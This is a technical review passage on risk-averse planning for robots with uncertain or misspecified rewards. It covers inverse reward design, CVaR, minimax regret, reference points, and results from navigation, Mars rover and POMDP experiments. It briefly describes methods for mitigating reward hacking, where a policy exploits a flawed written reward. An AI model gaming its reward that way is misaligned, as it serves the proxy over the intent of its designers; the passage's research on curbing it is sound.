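The constant makes the first function the worst for both routes, so the robot ignores the possibility that the moss is rare and crosses. Hadfield-Menell first said that the constants would also distort an average over the samples. Filan objected that they should cancel out, and Hadfield-Menell conceded that Filan might be right. In the table, crossing is on average 4 worse than the detour, with or without the constant.

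The remedy is to measure every cost relative to a chosen reference point. If the detour is the reference, its relative cost is always 0, while crossing has a worst case of 14, so the robot takes the detour. If crossing is the reference, the detour has a worst case of 6, so the robot crosses. The robot chooses the reference option unless another option is better under every sampled function. The reference therefore determines what the robot does when it is unsure. The robot cannot work this out for itself, so, as Hadfield-Menell put it, "you have to say what to do in that case."

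*Inverse Reward Design* compares three reference points. A very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is if the reference is the starting state. It looks for a trajectory like those it followed in training if the reference is the average features of its training behaviour. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward function, which comes close to minimax regret when the differences in reward are large. The training reference worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

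Filan also worried that a robot that interprets its instructions would be harder to predict than one that follows them literally. Hadfield-Menell answered that designers can build predictable behaviour into the reference point. This only helps if they choose the reference point deliberately, because if they leave the constants to the sampling algorithm, the fallback behaviour is accidental.

### Why not simply maximise expected utility?

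Filan asked why the robot should plan cautiously, when maximising expected utility is "the thing to do". Hadfield-Menell replied that maximising expected utility would, in practice, barely change the behaviour that the literal proxy produces. A robot that averages over its posterior gives an unfamiliar terrain its prior mean. He accepted that this is reasonable in expectation, since for all the robot knows, the new terrain could be a magic carpet that takes it straight to its target. Filan pointed out that the magic carpet involves uncertainty about how the world works, not about what people want. To illustrate uncertainty about what people want, he suggested a robot that can drive through lava unharmed but then burns anyone who touches it.

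The moss example supports Hadfield-Menell's reply, because the five sampled values average zero, the same as the literal cost. But the two rules choose different routes if the short route is made longer, raising its cost to 18, and a faulty classifier gives moss a cost of −20. The literal robot crosses because it calculates a total cost of −2. The averaging robot ignores the accidental figure, calculates a cost of 18 and takes the detour. Inference alone stops a robot from seeking out unfamiliar ground by mistake, but does not make it avoid such ground when crossing saves time.

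Hadfield-Menell defended avoidance mainly on the grounds that it brings in prior knowledge about the kinds of failure that can happen. He said that he and his colleagues had used a normal prior for rewards because they were "being lazy", and that they should have used a heavy-tailed one to allow for very bad failures. Filan replied that heavy tails would not be enough if they were symmetric. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the tail on the bad side should be heavy. The following table applies both points to the moss.

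| Possible costs of flattening the moss, equally likely | Expected cost of crossing | Choice (detour = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −5, 0, 5, 20 | 10 | cross |
| −40, −5, 0, 5, 40 | 10 | cross |
| −5, −5, 0, 5, 40 | 17 | detour |

With a lopsided prior, expected cost alone justifies the detour. Hadfield-Menell thought that if designers are already adjusting the prior to get the behaviour they want, it may be easier to change the objective. Risk aversion lets them allow for catastrophes and dead ends without specifying the prior exactly. He also suggested that conservative planning is probably better in expectation when maximising utility is only one part of a system and that part works with simplified representations of the world.

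These replies use caution as a substitute for knowledge that the model leaves out, without rejecting expected utility. They support caution in general but give no particular reason to choose CVaR over the worst case or any other cautious rule. They also depend on bad surprises being more frequent or more severe than good ones are beneficial. There is some reason to expect this for a delivery robot, because its owner writes down what she wants it to reach, so anything she forgot is more likely to be something it should leave alone than a second destination. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a robot searching for minerals.

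### CVaR over a distribution of rewards

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) looked for a compromise between optimizing for the mean and optimizing for the worst case. They object that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They think a self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner need not be very cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

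Their method, BROIL, calculates a policy's expected cost under each sampled cost function and calls the result K. It then picks the policy that minimises

η · E[K] + (1 − η) · CVaR(α)[K],

where η is the weight on the mean. (They work with rewards, write λ for η, and use 0.95 for the worst 5 per cent.) For the five moss values, the mean is 10 and the CVaR at level 0.2 is 30, so the robot crosses if η is above 0.7. With CVaR alone, it crosses only if α is above about 0.73.

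BROIL avoids the difficulties of applying CVaR to the total cost of a run. It averages over the chance events within each run before applying CVaR, so only uncertainty about the reward counts as risk. The problem becomes a linear program, which a laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few minutes. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

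Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration reached the exit using only white cells, which suggested that red cells were worse but not by how much. It also didn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and computed policies for the worst 5 per cent.

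| Objective | Route from the top right corner |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Short cut through red |
| CVaR of the reward | Short cut through the far right red cell |
| CVaR of the reward relative to the demonstrator's | Avoids red completely |

The two CVaR policies take different routes even though they use the same samples and level. In some samples white cells are also penalized, so a long route over white can be as bad as a short one over red. Measuring the reward relative to the demonstrator's changes this comparison, because the demonstrator also crossed white cells and would have been penalized for them too. The reference point therefore matters as much under CVaR as under the worst case, and a designer needs to choose it as well as α and η.

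### Mud that nobody demonstrated

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, moved from small grids to a simulated village with realistic sensors and vehicle movement. A person drove a robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud. The robot then had to navigate in places with mud. The baseline, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, gave grass a reward of −0.30 but left mud at zero because nothing in the demonstrations changed that value, so it ranked mud above grass.

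Ellis and colleagues instead computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, in which each terrain had a reward of −2, −1, 0 or 1. Their rule sets a terrain's reward to −2 if it is uncertain enough, and to its posterior mean otherwise. They tried the rule with a uniform prior and with one that encoded preferences between terrains. The table shows the share of the route spent in mud, averaged over five runs.

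| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| New method, uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| New method, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |

In the experiment by Ellis and colleagues, the robot seems to have avoided mud because the possible rewards averaged −0.5 before any demonstration, well below the reward of asphalt. Ellis and colleagues credit the robot's uncertainty about mud, but the risk-averse rule applied only above an uncertainty score of 0.99, and mud scored 0.98 with one prior and 0.80 with the other. The robot therefore used the posterior mean in both cases, so the experiment does not test the risk-averse rule. It is good evidence that a default of zero is dangerous, and it supports Hadfield-Menell's remark that a suitable prior can serve the same purpose as risk aversion.

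With the uniform prior, a slightly lower threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule for mud, but also for grass. Both would have had a reward of −2, so the robot could not have distinguished a terrain that the driver avoided from one that she never saw.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a cleaner example of caution changing a route. The learner knows the reward of every tile on a small grid except one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After seeing demonstrations, it estimates the value of crossing that tile at 8.0 and the value of going round at 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it goes round. If the value of going round stayed at 5.2, subtracting just over one standard deviation would be enough to change the route.

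### Asking the owner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well. In the moss example, if the owner tells the robot which of the five values is right, the robot crosses in four cases and takes the detour in the fifth, at an average cost of 7.2. A risk-neutral robot would otherwise always cross, at an average cost of 10, so asking saves it 2.8. Asking saves the more cautious worst-case robot 8.8, because it would otherwise always take the detour.

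Mindermann and colleagues introduced active inverse reward design in 2019. In this method, a robot shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which produces the best behaviour. It chooses the question it expects to learn most from. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) applied this to batches of environments collected during use, so that the robot could also learn about features missing from its original tests. With a single training environment, the robot came close to the right behaviour after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly. With batches of ten environments, one question answered separately in each was enough. When each new batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers.

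These answers came from a program that knew the true reward. Liampas acknowledges that real people would find the questions harder, because they would have to predict what behaviour each function causes. The cautious planner also showed the blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues described. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, it tended to stay near its starting point. It reached the best behaviour only once the questions had resolved that uncertainty, at which point the risk-neutral planner did too. Liampas warns that a robot with a very large penalty for variance might choose a certain harm over an uncertain benefit.

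*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human judgement to correct the written reward instead of planning around its faults. People compare trajectories from a policy trained on the written reward with trajectories from a trusted reference policy. The method then changes the reward only for transitions where the written reward was too high. Somebody has to run the flawed policy to get these comparisons, so the approach is safer in a simulator than in the real environment.

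### Worst cases without a prior over rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do not use a prior. They keep every reward function that is consistent with the feedback and choose the policy whose largest loss over this set is smallest. For planning, the loss is regret, so any constant added to a reward function cancels out and no reference point is needed. If the chosen policy's largest loss is still more than the owner can accept, the feedback is too limited for any policy to offer the guarantee she wants, and she must either give more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

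Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the written reward has a known correlation r with the intended one in the situations that a reference policy visits. In situations it never visits, the intended reward could be arbitrarily bad. For policies that stay within the visited situations, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is proportional to

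r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²).

Here E is the policy's average written reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the time they spend in each situation. For a positive E, the guarantee is positive only if E is greater than √((1 − r²) · χ²). Suppose a policy spends all its time in a situation where the reference policy spends 1 per cent. Then χ² is 99, and with r = 0.5 the written reward there must be more than about 8.6 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The reference policy has a guaranteed improvement of zero, so the agent falls back on it when no other policy passes this test.

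Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case returns in five environments than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. But a designer has to know r, which she can measure only if she can already score some behaviour by the reward she intended.

### When the unfamiliar thing is good, or everything is unfamiliar

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would walk past "a giant pot of gold". In the moss example, the worst-case robot takes the detour even though the moss may be a weed, in which case crossing would have been better by 26. Minimax regret includes this missed gain. The largest regret is 14 for crossing, if the moss is rare, and 26 for the detour, if it is a weed. If the robot has to commit to one route, it crosses under minimax regret. The two rules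 disagree because the possible gain is as large as the possible harm. If the moss could be worth at most 5, the detour's largest regret would be 11 and the robot would take the detour under both rules.

The method has a different problem when every route crosses something unfamiliar. Suppose the detour now crosses new gravel, with the same five possible penalties as the moss. The worst case is 30 for crossing the moss and 36 for the detour, so the robot takes the short route, as a risk-neutral robot would. If the detour also crosses unknown flowers with the same five possible penalties, its worst case rises to 56. The robot then flattens the moss simply because that route has fewer new things on it. When every unfamiliar feature has the same prior, worst-case planning favors routes with fewer unfamiliar features, whether or not those features matter.

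Staying at home may then look best. If a delivery brings in 26 and staying has a relative cost of zero, crossing has a worst-case relative cost of 4 and the gravel detour has one of 10. The robot therefore never leaves, although delivering by either route would be well worth it on average. This kind of cautious planning works when unfamiliar features are rare and there is usually a familiar way around them. Lavaland was built that way, with lava on only one cell in twenty.

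The robot must also be able to represent the feature it should avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that records terrain only as red, green and blue colour values and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the three. Probably no weights would come close to the intended reward, so the posterior would not contain it, and neither CVaR nor worst-case planning could correct for that. If moss and grass are the same shade of green, a robot trained on grass will drive over moss just as readily.

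## What caution costs in path length and performance

A cautious robot takes a longer route on every trip but benefits only on the few trips that would have gone wrong. In the running example, the detour has a cost of 16 and crossing has an average cost of 13.5, so avoiding the unfamiliar ground adds 2.5 per trip on average. A robot that minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR) would accept a safe route with an even higher certain cost, up to the CVaR of crossing.

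| α | Highest certain cost accepted | Excess over the average crossing | Implied price per robot saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3.5 | 550 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 10.5 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 31.5 | 3,350 |

The last column is calculated as if the whole excess were due to the risk of loss. Excluding losses, the average cost of crossing is 11.5, and a safe route saves one robot per 100 trips. At α = 0.1, the owner would therefore accept up to 33.5 in extra cost per trip, or 3,350 per robot saved, although losing a robot adds only 200 to the cost. If cost is proportional to distance, she would accept a safe route up to 4.5 times as long as the short one.

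### The frontier between average and tail cost

Most maps have more than two routes. Suppose the robot can also follow the edge of the unfamiliar ground. This route has a path cost of 12 if nothing fails, and it halves the probability of every failure.

| Route | Expected cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 13.5 | 45 |
| Skirt the edge | 13.75 | 29.5 |
| Detour | 16 | 16 |

These three routes form a frontier because switching from one to another lowers either the expected cost or the tail cost but raises the other. A second detour that always cost 18 would not be on the frontier, since the first detour has a lower expected cost and a lower tail cost. Each unit taken off the tail cost adds more to the expected cost as the routes become more cautious. Switching from the route with the lowest expected cost to the one that skirts the edge adds 0.25 to the expected cost and takes 15.5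 off the tail cost, while switching from there to the detour adds another 2.25 and takes off only 13.5.

One way to choose a route is to minimise a weighted sum of the two costs. The robot crosses if the weight on CVaR is below 1.6 per cent, skirts the edge if it is between 1.6 and 14 per cent, and takes the detour if it is higher. However, this method can miss some routes on the frontier. If skirting had an expected cost of 15 and a CVaR of 35, either crossing or the detour would have a lower sum at every weight.

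The owner can select such a route with a constraint on CVaR. The robot then takes the route with the lowest expected cost among those whose CVaR is within the limit. In the table, a limit of 30 selects skirting and a limit of 20 selects the detour. No route meets a limit of 15, but an owner who doesn't know the terrain may set that limit without realising this.

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) proposed a lexicographic rule, which ranks policies by CVaR first and uses expected cost only to break ties. Such ties are common in runs with many steps. Suppose a flood blocks the road on 10 per cent of trips, at a cost of 100. On the other trips, the robot can take either a route that always costs 20 or one that costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of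 trips. These are all flooded trips, so CVaR is 100 whichever route the robot takes on the others. The rule therefore selects the uncertain route, which lowers the expected cost of a trip from 28 to 21.7.

Chow and colleagues' method, which tracks a risk level, would choose the certain 20 because its risk level is zero after a dry start, and at that level it optimizes for the worst possible outcome. Rigter and colleagues report that their rule lowered the expected cost in four test problems, one of which used journey times from real traffic sensors. But their algorithm builds on the same recursion over risk levels, and Hau and colleagues later showed that this recursion can miss the policy with the best CVaR.

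The lexicographic rule removes waste but does not limit how much extra cost the robot accepts for caution. At α = 0.1, it would choose a safe route with a certain cost of 44.9 over crossing, because 44.9 is slightly below crossing's value of 45. An owner who finds this too cautious needs a weighted sum, a constraint or a larger α.

### A rover that checks the ground first

Lamarre and Kelly (2025), in *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, calculated part of such a frontier for a simulated Mars rover. They started from the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller has a road map but learns whether an uncertain road is open only on reaching it. In their version, an uncertain stretch can be slow instead of blocked, and the rover uses what it finds on one stretch to update its estimates for similar ones.

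The first map covers part of Jezero Crater, where the rover must get past a region of uncertain ground called Séítah. Four stretches are doubtful, and a longer route avoids them all. The rover covers 150 metres per Martian day where it can drive itself and 20 where people must guide it. Lamarre and Kelly gave each doubtful stretch a hypothetical rock density. They then drew 1,000 possible curves relating rock density to the chance that self-driving fails. After each observation, the rover updated the probability it assigned to each curve.

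| Level α | What the rover does first | Mean time (Martian days) | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads for the shortest doubtful stretch | 27.38 | 51.37 |
| 0.3 | Makes a small detour to inspect a similar stretch | 27.74 | 44.61 |
| 0.2 | Heads for a doubtful stretch closer to the start of the long route | 28.03 | 40.64 |
| 0.1 | Takes the long route | 38.75 | 38.75 |

Reducing α from 1 to 0.2 adds 2.4 per cent to the mean time and takes 21 per cent off the mean of the worst tenth. Reducing it further to 0.1 adds 38 per cent to the mean time and takes less than 5 per cent off the mean of the worst tenth. A weighted sum of these two means would favour the long route over the policy for 0.2 only if the worst tenth had a weight of more than 85 per cent.

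At α = 0.3, caution leads the rover to gather more information. It detours to inspect a stretch that is as rocky as another one it might need later. If the inspected stretch is easy, the rover heads for the shortest crossing. Otherwise, it goes straight to a safer alternative. This policy's worst outcome is slightly worse than the risk-neutral policy's, but much less likely.

Lamarre and Kelly also tested a larger map of a nearby region called Midway, with nine stretches that may be impassable. There, the rover already takes the long route at α = 0.3. When they removed the correlations between stretches, the policies for α = 1, 0.5 and 0.4 became identical, because the rover could no longer learn about one stretch from another.

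They calculated all these figures from the rover's beliefs, so the frontier is exact if those beliefs are right. It does not show how the policies would perform if the relation between rocks and driving speed were different.

### When a longer path takes no longer

Distance can be a poor measure of the downsides of caution. In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) tested plans for an underwater robot that inspects storage tanks. They used Koenig and Simmons's exponential-utility method to generate plans with different degrees of caution, then ran each plan repeatedly in a more detailed simulator with currents and varying visibility.

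| Plan | Path length (m) | Mean time (s) | Variance of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.23 | 293 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 47.48 | 297 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 63.73 | 322 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 34.19 | 294 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 57.73 | 305 | 0.10 |

Plan 4 is 36 per cent longer than plan 1 but takes only one second more, because plan 1 goes through a narrow gap where the robot has to slow down. Plan 2 is 88 per cent longer than plan 1 and almost as variable, so extra distance does not by itself make a plan more predictable.

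The gain in predictability is also small in practice. A variance of 1.92 means a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds on a trip of nearly five minutes. An owner would care far more about a collision with a tank, which the variance of travel time measures poorly.

Mars operators have made similar choices with real rovers. According to Lamarre and Kelly, the Perseverance team chose a longer route around a field of sand ripples instead of a shorter one through it, because the rover could drive itself quickly and reliably on the longer route.

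In the older grid experiments, caution could also add little to penalties or travel time. In the test by Chow and colleagues, it prevented nearly all failures and raised the average penalty on successful runs by only about 4 per cent. In Koenig and Simmons's grid, the safer path took two minutes longer. Both maps had a safe path not much longer than the risky one, and the effect of caution depends heavily on the alternatives available. In the driving task of Löhr and colleagues, the safe path was more than three times as long as the risky one, and taking it lowered the average reward by nearly a third.

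### Fewer collisions and fewer finished tasks

When a robot does not know exactly where it is, it plans with a belief, a probability distribution over its possible states. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR to this uncertainty at each step. Suppose a robot's next move costs 41 if it is standing near an edge, which it considers 5 per cent likely, and 1 otherwise. The expected cost is 3, but CVaR at level 0.1 is 21. Their planner uses 21 as the cost of this step and minimises the expected sum of these CVaR values across steps. This method differs from both static and nested risk, and existing planners can use it by changing only how they calculate cost.

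They tested the change on two existing planners in four simulated tasks, with 500 runs per combination and α = 0.1. The table shows the results for the planner POMCPOW before and after the change. Returns are rewards, so higher is better.

| Task | Mean return | Mean of the worst 10% | Dangerous events per run | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation past obstacles | −104.1 → −23.3 | −451.9 → −86.2 | 2.28 → 0.45 | 100% → 100% |
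| Pushing an object | −12.2 → −13.9 | −44.9 → −22.4 | 2.79 → 1.66 | 64% → 33% |
| Laser tag | −1.0 → −4.3 | −83.2 → −11.5 | 4.03 → 0.04 | 100% → 100% |
| Pac-Man | −9.6 → −14.5 | −67.6 → −45.5 | 0.90 → 0.57 | no goal |

In the navigation task, caution improved even the mean return. No policy can have a better mean return than an optimal risk-neutral one, so the standard planner must have performed well below its potential. Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner for the cautious objective and limited planning to four seconds per step, both of which may have contributed.

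Caution reduces performance more clearly in the pushing task. The robot has 30 steps to push an object to a goal, and the route passes close to an obstacle. With one planner, collisions fell by about 40 per cent, but the robot finished only half as many pushes. With the other planner, PFT-DPW, collisions fell from 2.83 to 1.78 per run, and the share of goals reached fell from 68 to 27 per cent.

The cautious planners had more collisions per completed push than the standard ones. The figure rose from 4.4 to 5.0 for POMCPOW and from 4.2 to 6.6 for PFT-DPW. If an owner who needed the object moved had the robot start again after every failed attempt, the cautious versions would therefore cause more collisions before it succeeded.

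Pariente and Indelman attribute the missed goals to the choice of α, but the rewards matter too. The share of goals reached halved while the mean return fell by only 1.7, because the penalties the robot avoided nearly made up for the goals it missed. The rewards must therefore have given little weight to finishing a push. Not every form of caution reduced the number of goals reached. A version of POMCPOW with nested risk had 2.18 collisions per run and reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, better than the standard planner on both counts. With PFT-DPW, however, nested risk made both figures worse.

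Caution can also lower the average return a lot while barely improving the worst outcomes. In Pac-Man, the cautious version of PFT-DPW lowered the mean return from −5.2 to −14.3, while the mean of the worst tenth of runs rose only from −43.0 to −42.7. It did reduce collisions with ghosts, from 0.73 to 0.53 per run. Because the method treats each step separately, it may avoid local danger without improving the worst runs as a whole.

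### Robots that stop moving

Moving obstacles create a different problem, because a robot can enter a gap that is safe now but about to close. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, May 2026) tested a planner that simulates possible movements of the obstacles before each command. The planner scores a command by the robot's average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk. A separate safety filter then checks the chosen command over a short distance and replaces it if necessary. The table shows the results of 60 runs per method on two simulated courses with bottlenecks.

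| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR score, safety filter, updated obstacle model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CVaR score, safety filter, fixed obstacle model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average risk, safety filter | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CVaR score without the filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Simple local planner | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the CVaR score alone, the robot ran out of time in more than a third of its runs and collided in nearly half. These figures mainly support the filter, although Han and Zhu consider both the filter and the score central to the planner's success. Replacing CVaR with the average risk changed the outcome of only one run in 60. The perfect record is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 4.9 per cent on the same courses, at 95 per cent confidence.

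Han and Zhu also added the safety filter to a standard navigation system. Success rose from 53 to 97 per cent across 30 runs, while the average duration rose from 18.0 to 31.7 seconds and the average path length from 0.82 to 0.93. Duration and path length may have risen partly because collisions ended many unfiltered runs early. On a public benchmark, two standard planners had official success rates of 97 and 93 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the full CVaR method.

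Han and Zhu chose CVaR over the single worst simulated future because one extreme sample can make a robot brake, hesitate or take an unnecessarily long detour. Drawing more samples makes an extreme one more likely. If 1 per cent of futures are disastrous, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 18 per cent with 20 samples and 63 per cent with 100. A robot that plans for the worst sample therefore becomes more cautious when a faster computer lets it draw more samples, even though the danger is the same. By contrast, an estimate of CVaR at a fixed level converges as the number of samples grows.

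A robot that minimizes CVaR can still end up staying where it is. Suppose the detour is closed and a missed delivery loses the owner 26 in income. Staying then costs 26, while crossing has a CVaR of 10 + 3.5/α, which is higher than 26 when α is below about 0.22. At α = 0.1 the robot stays, although crossing would leave the owner 12.5 better off on average. If the designers leave the lost income out of the cost function, staying costs nothing and even a risk-neutral robot never leaves.

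### Detours with dangers of their own

The running example treats the detour as perfectly safe, and Lamarre and Kelly likewise give the long route a fixed travel time. Real routes carry some risk along their whole length. Suppose the chance of loss per unit of distance is 0.03 per cent on familiar ground and 0.1 per cent on the unfamiliar short cut.

| Route | Length | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
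| Unfamiliar short cut | 10 | 1.0% |
| Familiar detour | 16 | 0.48% |
| Long familiar detour | 45 | 1.34% |

The 16-unit detour roughly halves the chance of loss, but the 45-unit detour increases it. A robot that treats familiar ground as perfectly safe would accept either at α = 0.1. Lowering α makes the robot more likely to choose a detour that increases the chance of loss, because it will accept longer routes while still ignoring the risk of familiar ground. As a rough rule, a route k times as long is safer only if its risk per unit of distance is less than 1/k of the short route's.

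Among moving obstacles, a robot's risk of collision depends on how long it travels as well as how far. A robot that brakes in a doorway may be in the way when the next obstacle arrives. This could explain some of the collisions Han and Zhu's robot had without the filter, but their figures do not separate collisions caused by hesitation from those caused by moving too soon.

### Setting the level from costs and data

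The same α can have very different effects in different settings. At α = 0.3, the Mars rover made a small inspection detour on one map and took the longest route on the other. Pariente and Indelman used α = 0.1 both where a collision could carry a penalty of 50 and where it could carry a penalty of 400, and CVaR does not adjust for that difference in scale.

A designer should therefore get the costs right before choosing α. If losing the robot adds 1,000 instead of 200, for example because it prevents later deliveries, the expected cost of crossing is 21.5 and even a risk-neutral robot takes the detour. Leaving the figure at 200 and using α = 0.3 gives nearly the same cost, 21.7, but leads to poor choices on other routes. If a route costs 10 and has a 30 per cent chance of a delay costing 5, the robot would accept up to 5 in extra cost to avoid a delay that adds only 1.5 on average. The costs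 should also include unfinished tasks, as the pushing experiment shows.

Once the costs are right, α can represent the owner's remaining dislike of bad outcomes. The designer could ask her for the highest certain cost she would accept instead of crossing. If she says 20, then 10 + 3.5/α = 20, so α is 0.35. One answer could be careless, so the designer should also ask about other routes and check that her answers imply similar levels. If the levels differ widely, CVaR at a single level does not describe her preferences.

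The designer can also calculate the frontier on typical maps and show the owner how much each level of caution lengthens the average trip. Lamarre and Kelly's method makes this easier because it can reuse the same search for different values of α. Their rover's owner would see that choosing an α of 0.1 instead of 0.2 adds 10.7 days to the average trip and saves 1.9 days in the worst tenth of trips.

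Small levels also need much more data. Both Pariente and Indelman and Han and Zhu derive error bounds proportional to 1/α. For a single route whose costs span a range R, the CVaR estimate from N independent runs has an error of at most

(R/α) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot's short route, R is 200. To guarantee an error of at most 5 with 95 per cent confidence, the designer needs about 11,800 runs at α = 0.5 and 295,000 at α = 0.1. The bound covers every distribution with that range, so it asks for more runs than most need. With the variance in the robot's table, a normal approximation gives about 270 and 6,700 runs. By either calculation, reducing α to a fifth requires 25 times as many runs.

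Few owners can run thousands of real crossings, so at a small α the designer has to rely on a simulator or on assumed probabilities. The designer should allow separately for errors in these, for example by using a credal set.

### Failures missing from the simulators

These experiments measure trade-offs only for failures that the researchers modeled. The rover's map marked the four or nine doubtful stretches in advance, and the pushing robot's planner had a model of the obstacle and its penalty. A simulator measures the extra time or distance of a cautious route fairly directly, but it measures the benefit only for the failures it contains.

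Failures missing from the simulation could change the comparison in either direction. Avoiding a short cut across unfamiliar ground is worth more than the simulation suggests if the ground hides a sinkhole, and less if the longer route drains the battery or wears out a wheel. Running more simulations does not resolve this, because a failure nobody programmed has zero probability in the simulator. After 500 simulated runs without a particular failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability in the simulator is below 0.6 per cent.

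A low α also does not make a planner avoid a failure missing from its model, unless the same route happens to avoid a listed danger. Lamarre and Kelly describe how the operators of the Mars rover Curiosity limited wheel damage partly by making small detours over gentler ground, and used observations from the surface to improve their maps of where sharp rocks might be. A planner could have chosen those detours deliberately only after someone had added wheel damage to its cost function.
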